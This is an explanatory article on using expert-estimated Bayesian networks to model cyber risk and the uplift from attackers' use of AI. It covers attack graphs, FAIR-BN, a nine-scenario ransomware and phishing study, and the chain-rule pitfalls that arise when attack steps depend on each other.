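# Bayesian networks for cyber risk estimated by experts

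## What a Bayesian network is and why cyber risk models use one

A Bayesian network is a set of variables joined by arrows that form no loops. Each variable has a probability distribution that depends only on the variables pointing to it. Engineers and ecologists have used such networks for years to estimate the risk of events too rare to produce good statistics. Since late 2025, researchers have also applied them to cyberattacks by attackers who use artificial intelligence (AI). Data on these attacks are also scarce, so experts have to supply many of the probabilities from judgement.

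Suppose an analyst wants to know how much damage ransomware (attacks that lock up a victim's data until the victim pays) will do to small companies in a year, and how much AI changes the figure. It is hard to calculate a success rate from past attacks because nobody has a good count of the attempts. Attackers publish little, and mostly about their successes. Victims can only report the attacks they detect, and they often keep quiet to protect their reputation. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem throughout their work on *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a study led by the AI risk organisation SaferAI. It models nine attack scenarios and is the fullest published example of using Bayesian networks estimated by experts to model cyber risk.

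The team behind that nine-scenario study had difficulty estimating how many attacks a ransomware group of about ten people attempts in a year. A published count of 493 million attempts worldwide in 2022 would mean about 160,000 for each criminal that year, a figure that is probably so high because the count includes every phishing email or automated scan. The team estimated 150 attempts per group from staff time, 350 from known successes and an assumed success rate, and 400 from the number of payouts a group would need to keep going. They settled on 200, with a range from 75 to 500.

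The evidence on how AI changes cyber risk is even more limited. Uplift studies, which compare people doing a task with and without AI, can only test AI that already exists. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a paper that grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) warn that the baseline for comparison, data on attacks without AI, will also become harder to obtain as attackers adopt AI in ways that outsiders cannot see.

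### Four factors, a baseline and an uplift

Safety engineers commonly define a risk by what can happen, how likely it is and how bad it would be, a triplet that Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, take from Kaplan and Garrick's work of 1981. To get a number out of it, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, the companion paper to the nine-scenario study, multiply how often someone starts a harmful chain of events, the probability that the chain runs to its end, and the harm that results. For deliberate attacks they split the frequency in two, because AI could tempt new people into trying and could also let the same people try more often. That leaves four risk factors:

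**risk = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per successful attack**

The result is in dollars per year. In the ransomware scenario, the most likely values were 10 groups and 200 attempts per group, and the team used a rough success probability of 10 percent. That makes 2,000 attempts and 200 successes a year. If each success caused 500,000 dollars of damage, which is an invented figure, the total would be 100 million dollars a year.

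The baseline is the estimated risk when attackers get no meaningful help from AI. In the nine-scenario study, baseline attackers have either no AI or AI that could not solve even the easiest of the study's test tasks. Uplift is the change from the baseline, in one factor or in the total, when attackers use AI of a given capability. Because the factors multiply, their uplifts multiply too. If AI doubled the number of attackers and raised the success probability from 10 to 15 percent, the total would triple.

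"AI of a given capability" has to be defined by something measurable. A risk indicator is a measurable quantity, such as a score on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), on which the model makes a risk factor depend. The nine-scenario study uses Cybench, which has 40 tasks in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. Experts then judge how likely an attack would be to succeed if the attackers' AI could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty. The main advantage of an indicator is that this question makes sense even for AI that does not exist yet. But nobody has data linking benchmark scores to the success of real attacks, so the link rests on the experts' judgement.

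### Conditional probability and the factorisation

The experts give a conditional probability. The probability of A given B, written $P(A \mid B)$, is the probability that both happen divided by the probability of B. If people with strong AI make 300 of 1,000 attempted attacks, and 60 of those 300 succeed, the probability of success given strong AI is 60/300, or 0.20.

Two events are independent if learning about one leaves the probability of the other unchanged. A and B are conditionally independent given C if, once C is known, learning B does not change the probability of A, so $P(A \mid B, C) = P(A \mid C)$. For example, if two criminal groups use the same AI tool, news that one of them broke into a company should raise an analyst's estimate of the other's chance of success, since it suggests that the tool is good. If the analyst already knew exactly how good the tool was, and the groups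 had nothing else in common, the news would not change that estimate.

A Bayesian network is a way to write down many such assumptions at once. Each variable is a node. The nodes with arrows into it are its parents, and a node without parents is a root node. For any set of variables, the rules of probability allow the analyst to build up the probability of a complete combination of values by multiplying: the first variable's probability, then the second's given the first, then the third's given the first two, and so on. In a network, each variable needs only its parents:

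$$P(x_1, \ldots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i)$$

Each omission from the long version assumes that some variables are conditionally independent. These assumptions greatly reduce the number of probabilities needed. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 possible combinations, but if no variable has more than three parents, at most 80 conditional probabilities determine the probability of every combination. Each node has a conditional probability table, which lists its probabilities for every combination of its parents' states.

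### A network with three nodes

The smallest useful example is the chain AI capability → attack success → damage for a single attempted attack. All the numbers are invented.

| AI capability | Probability |
|---|---|
| Low | 0.70 |
| High | 0.30 |

| AI capability | Attack succeeds | Attack fails |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| High | 0.20 | 0.80 |

| Attack | Large damage | Small or no damage |
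|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Fails | 0.00 | 1.00 |

How likely is large damage if the analyst does not know which AI the attacker has? This is a marginal probability, the probability of one node's state after adding up over all the states of the others. The analyst first finds the probability of success:

$$P(\text{success}) = 0.70 \times 0.10 + 0.30 \times 0.20 = 0.13$$

and then the probability of large damage:

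$$P(\text{large damage}) = 0.13 \times 0.40 + 0.87 \times 0.00 = 0.052$$

So about one attempt in nineteen causes large damage. If the analyst fixes capability at "low" as the baseline, the probability of large damage is 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.04. With capability fixed at "high", it is 0.08, twice the baseline.

The example has no direct arrow from capability to damage, so it assumes that AI makes no difference once an attack has succeeded. That may well be false, for instance if AI helps criminals pick richer victims. With that arrow added, the damage table would need a row for each combination of capability and success. If successful attacks with high-capability AI did large damage 50 percent of the time instead of 40 percent, the probability of large damage at high capability would rise from 0.08 to 0.10, and the uplift from 2 to 2.5. The nine-scenario study does include an arrow from benchmark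 score to damage.

The example also shows why a network is more accurate than multiplying averages when two quantities depend on the same factor. Suppose AI capability also affects the number of attackers, with 10 groups active when it is low and 20 when it is high, each making one attempt. On average there are 13 groups with a success probability of 0.13, which multiply to 1.69 successes. The correct expected number is 0.70 × 10 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 20 × 0.20 = 1.9. Multiplying the averages underestimates this by 11 percent because it ignores that there are more attackers when each attempt is more likely to succeed.

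Jackson and colleagues, in the workshop paper, criticize some models in the style of Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) for often treating variables as independent or only weakly correlated. FAIR is an established scheme that splits cyber risk into the frequency of threats, vulnerability and the size of losses. A shared parent node corrects this problem only to the extent that the parent explains the connection between the variables. The error above disappears when the analyst fixes capability at one level, but easy attacks may draw in more attackers for reasons unrelated to AI. Murray and colleagues, in the methodology paper, expect such an effect but leave it out to keep the calculation manageable.

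### Uncertain estimates and variable attacks

So far every probability has been a single number, but an expert is more likely to give a range, such as 5 to 25 percent for the success probability of an attack. This range reflects the expert's ignorance of the average success rate, which is called epistemic uncertainty. It is easily confused with aleatory uncertainty, which is chance variation between attacks. Even if everybody knew that the success probability was exactly 10 percent, 200 attempts a year would bring 20 successes only on average, and in most years the count would fall between about 12 and 28. Better evidence would narrow the expert's range but would not reduce this yearly variation.

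Touzet and colleagues attribute most of the uncertainty about advanced AI to lack of knowledge. There is little history to learn from, and outside researchers often have no access to the models' inner workings. Even the developers cannot fully explain how their systems work, because they train the systems on data instead of designing them part by part.

Analysts use Monte Carlo simulation to carry the experts' ranges through to the total. They draw many random values from the model's distributions and look at how the results spread. In a network, the computer draws values for the root nodes first, then for the nodes that depend on them, and so on down the arrows. One draw might give 8 groups, 150 attempts per group, an 8 percent chance of success per attempt and 300,000 dollars of damage per success, or about 29 million dollars a year. Another might give 30 groups, 400 attempts, 15 percent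 and 900,000 dollars, or about 1.6 billion. After thousands of draws, the results approximate the distribution of the total. A few very large results can pull the average far above the typical result, so multiplying the experts' most likely values, as in the 100-million-dollar example, does not generally give the expected damage.

The meaning of the spread in the results depends on what the computer drew at random. Murray and colleagues use a single loop, in which all the randomness represents the experts' uncertainty about the factors and none represents luck from year to year. If 5 percent of the results from such a model lie above a billion dollars, the experts' answers imply a 5 percent chance that the *expected* yearly damage is above a billion. They do not imply that damage will exceed a billion in one year out of twenty. The methodology paper is a little loose about this. Its abstract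 refers to the probability that annual damages exceed some amount, while its introduction refers, more accurately, to confidence about expected annual damage. A claim about actual years would need two loops, an outer one that draws the factors and an inner one that simulates the attacks. Murray and colleagues mention this extension in a footnote but leave it out for simplicity.

### The choice of a network and its origins

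Other methods can do parts of the job. A fault tree, for example, traces a failure back to the combinations of causes that could produce it, and the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975 applied fault trees to nuclear power on a large scale. Murray and colleagues include tree-like fragments in their networks but find that trees alone handle shared causes and uncertain inputs poorly. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a paper from the University of California, Berkeley, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) also prefer networks. They list Monte Carlo simulation as an alternative because it typically needs historical data to set its distributions. This contrast seems overstated, since the SaferAI team runs Monte Carlo simulation through a network and takes many of the distributions from experts.

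The Berkeley paper also credits networks with an ability to "handle data scarcity while still producing meaningful results", which is true in a limited sense. A network puts test results, incident reports and opinions in a common form, and it lets a critic trace the total back to the numbers behind it. But it adds no information, and Jackson and colleagues accept that the data may turn out too thin for a complex network to show whether a risk has crossed a threshold. Standard networks also cannot contain loops, so they need extensions to represent how attackers and defenders react to each other.

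The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed Bayesian networks in the 1980s, and his 1988 book is the usual reference. Fields with few accidents to count adopted them. The Berkeley paper cites a 2007 study by Pollino and colleagues that used experts' judgements to assess ecological risks, 2013 work by Khakzad and colleagues on accidents that spread between units of an industrial plant, and a 2021 study of ship collisions by Vojković and colleagues. In cybersecurity, Wang and colleagues combined FAIR with a Bayesian network in 2020 and called the result FAIR-BN. The nine-scenario study applied networks to attackers who use AI in December 2025, and the Berkeley paper proposed in January 2026 using them to set limits on acceptable risk. In September 2026, the workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues still found no consensus on which kind of diagram suits which AI risk.

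## Choosing the nodes and arrows

Analysts can model the same ransomware attack with very different networks, depending on whose risk they want to estimate. A company's security team may want a node for every weak spot in its own computers. A government that wants to know how much AI adds to ransomware damage across the country needs nodes that apply to thousands of victims. The choice also determines which data are useful. The security team can learn more from a scan of its own computers than from crime statistics, while the reverse is true for the government.

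### Bayesian attack graphs

The most detailed designs are Bayesian attack graphs, which model a specific computer network. Each node is a true-or-false condition, such as "this server has a known flaw" or "the attacker has full control of this server". An arrow means that an attacker who has reached one condition can try to reach the next by exploiting a flaw. Liu and Man first proposed these graphs in 2005, according to the survey *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013).

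This early work did not specify how to calculate the probabilities, as Poolsappasit, Dewri and Ray (2012), in *Dynamic Security Risk Management Using Bayesian Attack Graphs*, complained. Their own solution uses the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a public scheme for rating software flaws. They multiply three of its ratings, which cover how remotely an attacker can exploit the flaw, how simple this is and how little logging in it takes:

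$$P(\text{exploit succeeds}) = 2 \times \text{access vector} \times \text{access complexity} \times \text{authentication}$$

In the version of CVSS in use at the time, a flaw that attackers could exploit easily over the internet without logging in scored 2 × 1.0 × 0.71 × 0.704, or almost exactly 1. The formula saves the analyst from asking experts about every flaw. But it only converts a rating of how easy a flaw is to exploit into a number between 0 and 1, and it doesn't use data on how often real attacks succeed.

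The paper's smallest example has four nodes. The administrator believes that there is a 70 percent chance of a remote attack on a file server. The attacker can exploit a flaw in the server's file-transfer program with probability 0.85, and a flaw in its remote-login program with probability 0.70. The file-transfer flaw then leads to full control of the server with probability 0.65, while the remote-login flaw always does. Full control is an OR node, which means that either route is enough. (At an AND node, the attacker would need both.) The probability that the server falls is therefore

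$$0.70 \times (0.70 + 0.30 \times 0.85 \times 0.65) = 0.61$$

A program can draw the graph for larger networks. Poolsappasit and colleagues gave their program a list of 13 flaws in a test network of eight computers, and it produced a graph containing 20 attack scenarios. They also added nodes for 13 possible defences, which an administrator could combine in 8,192 ways. Each defence lowers some of the probabilities in the tables of the nodes it protects. In the four-node example, stricter access control cuts the probability of full control from 1.00 to 0.50 for an attacker who has exploited both flaws. The 0.50 is a judgement, because CVSS does not rate how well defences work.

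Program-generated graphs often contain loops, which a Bayesian network cannot have. For instance, an attacker with full control of a machine can install a flawed program that gives them full control again. Poolsappasit and colleagues delete such loops because the attacker gains nothing by following them. *Cyclic Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2020) instead presents a way to calculate without removing the loops. Calculation can also take a lot of time and memory. In *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2015), Muñoz-González, Sgandurra and colleagues reduced both in tests on artificial graphs. *Efficient Attack Graph Analysis through Approximate Inference* (2016) uses approximations.

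### FAIR-BN

An attack graph shows how likely a server is to be compromised, but a company setting its security budget also needs to know how often attacks come and what they cost. *A Bayesian Network Approach for Cybersecurity Risk Assessment* (Wang, Neil and Fenton, 2020) presents FAIR-BN, which covers both and has a node for each quantity in the FAIR scheme.

Most arrows in FAIR-BN represent arithmetic. In an invented example, attackers come across a company's customer database 100 times a year and act on 30 percent of these occasions, making 30 attempts. FAIR defines vulnerability as the probability that the attackers' capability exceeds the strength of the defences. If vulnerability is 20 percent, the company can expect six loss events a year. Each event causes a primary loss, such as repair costs, and may also cause a secondary loss, such as customers who leave. If the primary loss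 is 50,000 dollars, and one event in three also causes a secondary loss of 150,000 dollars, the expected loss is 600,000 dollars a year.

Company records or experts need to supply only the inputs, because the network calculates the other nodes from them. FAIR-BN also randomly draws the number of loss events and then a separate loss for each event. Its result therefore includes random variation from year to year, which the nine-scenario study leaves out.

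FAIR already had its own software, but Wang and colleagues argue for a network mainly because it is more flexible. The older software describes every input with a triangular distribution, set by a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum, and saves time by reusing stored results. Wang and colleagues compared this software and their network, FAIR-BN, with a simulation of a million draws. With triangular inputs, both agreed with the simulation about equally well. In four tests with other shapes, the older software's average distance from the simulation was 0.22 and FAIR-BN's was 0.035, where 0 is a perfect match. FAIR-BN therefore does the arithmetic more accurately, but the tests don't show whether its losses match real ones, because the simulation used the same inputs.

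*Incorporating FAIR into Bayesian Network for Numerical Assessment of Loss Event Frequencies* (Le, Chen and colleagues, 2018) presents a network for part of FAIR, applied to threats to electricity grids. The difficulty was that FAIR sorts threats into five classes but offers no way to rank threats within the same class.

The analyst can also replace a single node with a more detailed model. Wang and colleagues replace the vulnerability node with a small network of three weak points and two defences. Each defence's effectiveness depends on its design and on how widely the company has installed it. An attack graph could also replace this node.

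In another extension, they let the attacker react to the defender. A defence costs 100 units and a successful attack costs 200. The attacker sees whether the defence is there and brings a matching capability with probability 0.9 if it is and 0.7 if it is not. With invented success rates, the expected cost is 128 with the defence and 144 without it, which implies that attacks succeed 14 percent of the time with the defence and 72 percent without it. The company should therefore buy the defence. The defender moves first and the attacker responds, so the arrows form no loop. Further rounds would need new copies of the nodes, which some attack graphs already use to represent time. Wang argues in the thesis *A Bayesian-Network-Based Framework for Risk Analysis and Decision Making in Cybersecurity* that models of the game between attacker and defender can help defenders adjust their measures as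 conditions change.

### The nine-scenario study

Neither attack graphs nor FAIR-BN has a node for AI, and both describe a single defender. The nine-scenario study estimates how much AI adds to the yearly damage from a whole type of attack, so its nodes have to apply to many attackers and victims.

Murray and colleagues define a scenario by its actor, its target and its method. They rank actors on a five-level scale, from amateurs to the most capable states. They sort targets into four groups, such as organisations rich in money or data, using the critical sectors on official American and British lists. They started with an existing list of attack methods, but found that some entries, such as phishing, are only one step of an attack, so they worked out complete attacks with cybersecurity experts. They did not vary the strength of the defences separately because they assumed the choice of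 target determines it.

Combining actors, targets and methods gives far too many scenarios to model. The team favoured scenarios that have been common, and dropped unrealistic ones, near duplicates and those where they expected AI to make little difference. The remaining nine are phishing by amateurs, data theft, the sale of stolen access, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a service until it fails), ransomware against small and large companies, sabotage of small and large infrastructure sites, and espionage by leading states. The ransomware and sabotage scenarios come in pairs to test whether AI helps attackers move up to larger, better defended victims. Because the team kept only scenarios where they expected AI to help, the results don't measure how much AI adds to cyberattacks on average.

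**Why not attack trees?** An attack tree breaks an attacker's goal down into steps and alternative routes. The team considered drawing one for a typical company network and letting it stand for all the victims in a scenario. They rejected this for three reasons:

- One network cannot represent the different effects that AI may have on different networks.
- Data on specific network set-ups are scarce.
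- A detailed tree may need more estimates than experts can possibly give, and with so many numbers the model could end up fitting quirks in thin data.

The same objections would apply to a Bayesian attack graph used for this purpose, but they are much weaker for a company that can scan its own network.

The team used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour, to choose which attack steps become nodes. It lists 14 tactics, which are objectives such as initial access, lateral movement (spreading from one computer to others) and exfiltration (copying data out). They preferred it to the Cyber Kill Chain, a scheme from the defence company Lockheed Martin, because ATT&CK's larger set of tactics can describe both simple and complex attacks.

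A tactic gets a node only if failing at it would defeat the whole attack. Reconnaissance, for example, is often preparation that every attempt needs. In those cases the team gives it a success probability of 100 percent and does not count a complete failure to prepare as an attempt. Good reconnaissance then raises the chance of success at later steps. The team sometimes treats evading defences the same way, because an attacker who gets through the other steps has already evaded the defences, and a separate node would count this twice.

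ATT&CK also divides each tactic into techniques, which are specific methods. The team splits a tactic into techniques only if AI's ability at each one must be measured separately, and includes only those that are essential to the scenario. It does not split tactics that nearly always succeed, since splitting them would hardly change the result. It also leaves tactics whole when nobody knows how the attacker would proceed, as with many state operations. When the team splits a tactic, the attacker may need all the techniques to succeed, may try several and need only one to work, or may have to choose one and rely on it.

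Using a single node for a repeated step keeps the networks small but makes some questions harder. An attacker may use lateral movement five times in one attack, and later attempts may be easier because the first method still works. The experts must combine all five attempts in their heads to estimate that one node. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this may lower the quality of the estimates.

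The root nodes of each network are two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. A root node's state is the hardest task on that benchmark that the attackers' AI can solve in a single attempt. Arrows lead from the benchmarks to the tactics, the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage, each of which depends on only one benchmark. The team generally uses Cybench for factors that involve cryptography or creative use of tools, and BountyBench for those that involve exploiting flaws in real systems. Further arrows link each tactic to the next, so that multiplying the probabilities along the chain gives the chance that the whole attack succeeds.

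The benchmarks fit some scenarios badly. Neither includes tasks in social engineering, which means deceiving people, so anyone estimating the phishing scenario has to guess an AI's skill at deception from its skill at hacking.

The sale of stolen access caused a different problem. A criminal who sells access may send thousands of emails in one campaign, but each break-in has a single victim. The team models the individual break-ins and assumes that preparing the campaign always succeeds. Most of the harm comes later, when a buyer uses the access for another attack such as ransomware. That attack is not in the network, so the team estimated its cost only roughly. They suggest joining the scenarios' networks in future.

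### A phishing network with defences

In the Berkeley paper, Jackson and colleagues sketch a network for phishing that includes the defenders. Its outcome is whether an employee opens a malicious email. The nodes include the AI's command of language on the attackers' side and email filtering on the defenders' side. They also suggest nodes for the credibility of the message, the type of attacker, the share of attacks that defences detect and the speed at which defenders adapt. An arrow from one node to another means that the first probably influences the second.

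Jackson and colleagues use the network only as an illustration, not to estimate an actual risk, and they describe their experiments as "toy" models. They list data that could inform the nodes, such as tests of AI models and reports on attackers' current methods. For the defensive nodes, they suggest measuring how much worse filters perform on personalised messages, whether staff training still works and how often organisations update their detection systems. But they find no standard method for turning such results into probabilities. The network's outcome, an employee opening an email, is also far from a measure of damage in dollars, because most of the attack happens after that.

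Even so, the sketch shows why defensive nodes matter. Jackson and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Heiding and others in which 54 percent of people clicked on links in phishing emails that AI had produced automatically, compared with 12 percent for ordinary ones. In the same study, an AI model detected 97 percent of phishing emails with no false alarms. Suppose, using invented figures, that ordinary filters stop 50 percent of phishing emails and filters with AI stop 90 percent. If attackers and defenders both adopt AI, the share of sent phishing emails that lead to a click falls from 6 percent to 5.4 percent, even though each email that gets through is 4.5 times as likely to be clicked.

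The table compares the four designs.

| Design | What a node stands for | What an arrow means | Main data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian attack graph | A weakness or level of access in one computer network | An attacker can try to get from one to the other | Network map, scan for flaws, CVSS ratings |
| FAIR-BN | A component of one organisation's yearly loss | One quantity enters the calculation of the next | Company records, experts' ranges |
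| Nine-scenario study | A benchmark score, a tactic or another risk factor for a type of attack | The estimate for one depends on the state of the other | Incident data for the baseline; estimates by experts, or by language models in their place, for the effect of AI |
| Berkeley phishing sketch | A feature of the AI, the attacker or the defence | One probably influences the other | Tests of AI and of filters, threat reports, studies of employees |

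### What a missing arrow asserts

An arrow allows one variable to affect another, but the experts may still decide that the effect is zero. Leaving an arrow out is a stronger claim, because it assumes that the two variables are conditionally independent given the later one's parents.

Some missing arrows matter only in certain calculations. In the nine-scenario study, no arrow connects Cybench and BountyBench, and they have no common parent. This makes no difference when the analyst fixes both scores. But an analyst who is unsure about both scores and gives each its own distribution treats them as independent, although an AI that does well on one probably does well on the other.

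The omission of defenders' reactions is more serious. The study has no node for new defences, so its models can't show better AI leading to better protection and fewer successful attacks. Murray and colleagues say that others can easily extend the models, and they justify the omission by arguing that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. That argument is reasonable for the period just after a new AI system appears, but weaker for the study's estimates about future AI that solves every task in the benchmarks, since defenders may have had time to respond by then. Those estimates are best read as the effect of stronger AI on unchanged defences.

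The missing node also makes the question for the experts ambiguous. An expert who estimates the chance of a break-in with very strong AI may picture today's defences or may assume that companies will have improved them. Experts who make different assumptions are answering different questions, and the network would not show that difference.

The study also treats each tactic as either succeeding or failing, with no partial success. The network therefore cannot distinguish a break-in that leaves traces from one that does not, even though traces make it easier for the victim to stop the attacker later. Murray and colleagues chose this simplification to keep the models manageable, reduce the number of estimates and lower the risk of fitting the models to quirks in the data.

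The overall chance of success can still be right if the experts average correctly over silent and careless break-ins. But some effects of AI would appear at the wrong node. If AI made break-ins quieter without making them more frequent, the node for initial access would show no uplift, and the experts would have to remember to raise their estimates for the later tactics.

The damage factor is harder to fix in this way. The four-factor formula assigns no cost to an attack that fails at the last step, but an attacker stopped just before locking the files may already have copied customer records, and the victim still has to pay for the clean-up.

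A third state for each tactic, such as "succeeded but left traces", would capture some of this. But the experts would then have to estimate the probability of two kinds of success for each of the two ways the previous tactic could have succeeded, which is about four probabilities for every one they give now.

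## How success at one step depends on the others

An attacker who has just broken into a company is probably more skilled than the average attacker, and the company is probably less well defended than the average company. Both make the attacker's next step more likely to succeed. A model that multiplies the average success rates of the steps can therefore badly underestimate how often whole attacks succeed.

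An invented example shows how large the error can be. An attack succeeds only if all three of its steps succeed. Half of the attackers are skilled and succeed at each step with probability 0.9. The other half are unskilled and succeed at each step with probability 0.1. Once the attacker's type is known, the steps are independent.

Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at each of three steps with probability 0.9, while the rest succeed at each step with probability 0.1. A skilled attacker completes all three steps with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, and an unskilled one with probability 0.1³ = 0.001, so the average is 0.365. An analyst who can't tell the two types apart sees only an average success rate of 0.5 at each step. Multiplying the three averages gives 0.5³ = 0.125, about a third of the correct figure.

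### The chain rule

The analyst can get the right answer without knowing anyone's type by using conditional probabilities. Let $s_i$ stand for success at step $i$. By the definition of conditional probability, the chance of passing the first two steps is $P(s_1)\,P(s_2 \mid s_1)$. Multiplying this by $P(s_3 \mid s_1, s_2)$ gives the chance of passing all three. Continuing in the same way for $n$ steps gives the chain rule:

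$$P(s_1, \ldots, s_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(s_i \mid s_1, \ldots, s_{i-1})$$

In the example, half of the attackers pass step 1, and 90 percent of those who pass are skilled. An attacker who passes step 1 therefore has a 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 chance of passing step 2. Almost 99 percent of the attackers who pass both steps are skilled, so their chance of passing step 3 is 0.89. The chance of passing all three steps is 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89, or about 0.365.

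The chain rule holds however the steps affect each other and in whatever order the analyst lists them. It requires only one probability per step. If the ninth step of an attack had the eight earlier ones as parents, its conditional probability table would have 256 rows, but only the row in which all eight have succeeded affects the chance that the whole attack succeeds.

### Conditioning on the previous step alone

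In the nine-scenario study, Murray and colleagues start from the chain rule and then simplify it. For each tactic, they ask the experts to take only the success of the previous tactic as given:

$$P(s_i \mid s_{i-1}, B)$$

Here $B$ is the AI's score on the relevant benchmark, or the baseline. They argue that this gives the same overall probability of success, because the attack fails if any tactic fails.

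The simplification can be wrong even when an attack fails if any step fails. This happens in the example if attackers try every step regardless of earlier failures. Some of those who pass step 2 have then failed step 1, and only 90 percent of those who pass step 2 are skilled. Their chance of passing step 3 is 0.82 instead of 0.89, so the estimated chance that the whole attack succeeds is 0.336, which is 8 percent too low.

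| What the analyst takes as given | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success at all earlier steps | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.365 |
| Success at the previous step only | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.336 |
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.125 |

The simplification is exact if each step can succeed only when all the earlier ones have. If attackers in the example stop at their first failure, everyone who passes step 2 has also passed step 1, so the analyst gets 0.89 and 0.365 again. This requires that failing a step make the later steps impossible, but the study's argument is only that it makes the whole attack fail.

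Many steps of real attacks meet this condition. For example, attackers must get into a company's network before they can explore it. But the study allows the tactics to come in any order, and its ransomware scenario includes some that don't build on each other. In that scenario, command and control, the channel through which attackers direct their software inside the network, comes after lateral movement and collection (gathering the data to steal). Attackers can set up this channel soon after breaking in, so a working channel does not mean that they have collected anything. The next tactic, exfiltration, may therefore be much less likely to succeed given only a working channel than given success at all the earlier steps.

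The order of the steps can also change the result when each step is conditioned only on the previous one. Suppose one of the three steps in the example is pure luck, with a success probability of 0.5 for both types of attacker. The correct probability for the whole attack is then 0.205. Conditioning only on the previous step gives 0.205 if the lucky step comes last, but 0.125 if it comes in the middle, because passing the lucky step is no evidence that the attacker is skilled.

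The error grows with the number of steps. The ransomware scenario has nine steps that can fail, and their baseline probabilities multiply to 6.4 percent. Suppose another nine-step attack has two types that differ much less, with success rates of 0.7 and 0.5 at every step. The correct probability that the whole attack succeeds is 2.1 percent. Conditioning on the previous step alone gives 1.3 percent, and multiplying the averages gives 1.0 percent.

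Fixing this would take almost no extra work. The analyst can define each node as "this step and all the earlier ones have succeeded" and word the questions to match. The experts would still give one number per step for each level of AI.

The study's numbers may be better than its formula. The team's baseline estimate for lateral movement assumes that the attacker has already gained higher privileges, although another tactic, discovery, comes between the two. In a workshop on the ransomware scenario, some cybersecurity experts gave the last technical step a probability near 100 percent with very capable AI, reasoning that an attacker who had completed all the earlier steps would know the victim's systems well. They were considering the whole history of the attack, as the chain rule requires.

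### Hidden common causes

The attacker's skill in the example is a hidden common cause, because it affects several steps but has no node of its own. The victim's defences can be one too. In explaining their ransomware estimates, Murray and colleagues mention networks without internal barriers under privilege escalation, discovery and lateral movement, and a shortage of security staff under execution (running the attacker's code), discovery and lateral movement. A company with both problems is an easier target at all four steps.

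The most direct remedy is to add the common cause as a parent node. In the example, a node for skill with two equally likely states would make the three steps conditionally independent, and the network would give 0.365. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues suggest such parents for shared causes like skill. If the analyst can't identify the cause, they suggest a copula, a mathematical function that makes events tend to occur together without changing the probability of each one. They left copulas out of the cyber models for simplicity, and those models have no node for skill either. Adding a skill node would require the experts to estimate every step separately for each type of attacker.

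The team argues that conditioning on a benchmark score already captures some of the dependence between steps. It does, to the extent that the dependence comes from differences in AI capability. If the "skilled" attackers in the example were the ones with better AI, fixing the AI's capability would leave only one type of attacker, and multiplying the success rates would be correct. But if all the attackers use the same AI and differ in their own skill, fixing the benchmark score leaves the dependence in place. It also doesn't remove dependence caused by differences between victims.

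Each scenario limits these differences by specifying the attackers' level and the kind of victim. Even so, the workshop experts distinguished between weaker and stronger ransomware groups within the same scenario. Some thought AI might help the weaker groups but add little to the stronger ones.

Multiplying the average success rates would distort the uplift as well as the baseline. Suppose an attack has three steps, half the attackers are skilled, and AI raises the unskilled attackers' success rate at each step from 0.1 to 0.5 while the skilled attackers' rate stays at 0.9. The correct probability of the whole attack succeeding rises from 0.365 to 0.427, an uplift by a factor of 1.17. An analyst who multiplies the averages gets a rise from 0.125 to 0.343, a factor of 2.7, and so underestimates the risk while overestimating the effect of AI.

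AI that helps attackers can also lower a conditional probability, which experts may not expect. With this AI, the chance of passing step 3 after passing the first two falls from 0.89 to 0.81, because more unskilled attackers now get that far, even though nobody has become worse at it. Estimates of uplift for the later steps of an attack can therefore correctly be lower for AI that can solve harder tasks, although Murray and colleagues say they never should be.

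The mix of attackers also depends on how often each type attacks. Some workshop experts pointed out that weaker groups may contribute less to the average because they attack less often. They noted that the top eight sellers of stolen access account for 80 percent of listings. In the original example, if skilled attackers made four times as many attempts as unskilled ones, the probability that an attempt succeeds would be 0.583 instead of 0.365. The average should be over attempts because the risk formula multiplies this probability by the number of attempts.

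Some common causes make attackers who succeed at one step more likely to fail at another. Suppose half of the attackers work fast and noisily, with a 0.9 chance of breaking in but only a 0.1 chance of staying unnoticed afterwards. The other half work slowly and quietly, and their chances are the reverse. Each type completes both steps with probability 0.09, but multiplying the average chances for the two steps gives 0.25. An analyst who ignores dependence can therefore overestimate the chance that an attack succeeds, as well as underestimate it.

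### Why the wording of the question matters

The chain rule uses the expert's answer to "Of the attackers who have completed steps 1 and 2, what fraction succeed at step 3?", which is correctly 0.89. An expert who is asked only "How often do attackers succeed at step 3?" can correctly answer 0.5.

Murray and colleagues describe their probabilities in the methodology paper as conditional on the success of previous steps. But their standard prompt for language models, which stand in for experts in most scenarios, is less clear. In it, the team asks for the average success rate at a step across attempts that vary in the attacker's skill and the victim's defences. The main question does not mention earlier steps, although the team could add the condition in a space for assumptions. In the example, the model's answer should be 0.5 if "attempts" covers everyone who starts the attack, but 0.89 if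 it covers only the attackers who reach the step, provided that attackers stop when they fail.

The condition also helps experts avoid counting the same obstacle twice. In the ransomware scenario, the team lowered the probability of lateral movement partly because some companies isolate their backups from the network. They then tried not to count good backup habits again in the final step, where the attackers lock the files. An expert who estimated that step for all companies, including those where the attack had already failed, would make the whole attack look too difficult.

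### Alternative techniques

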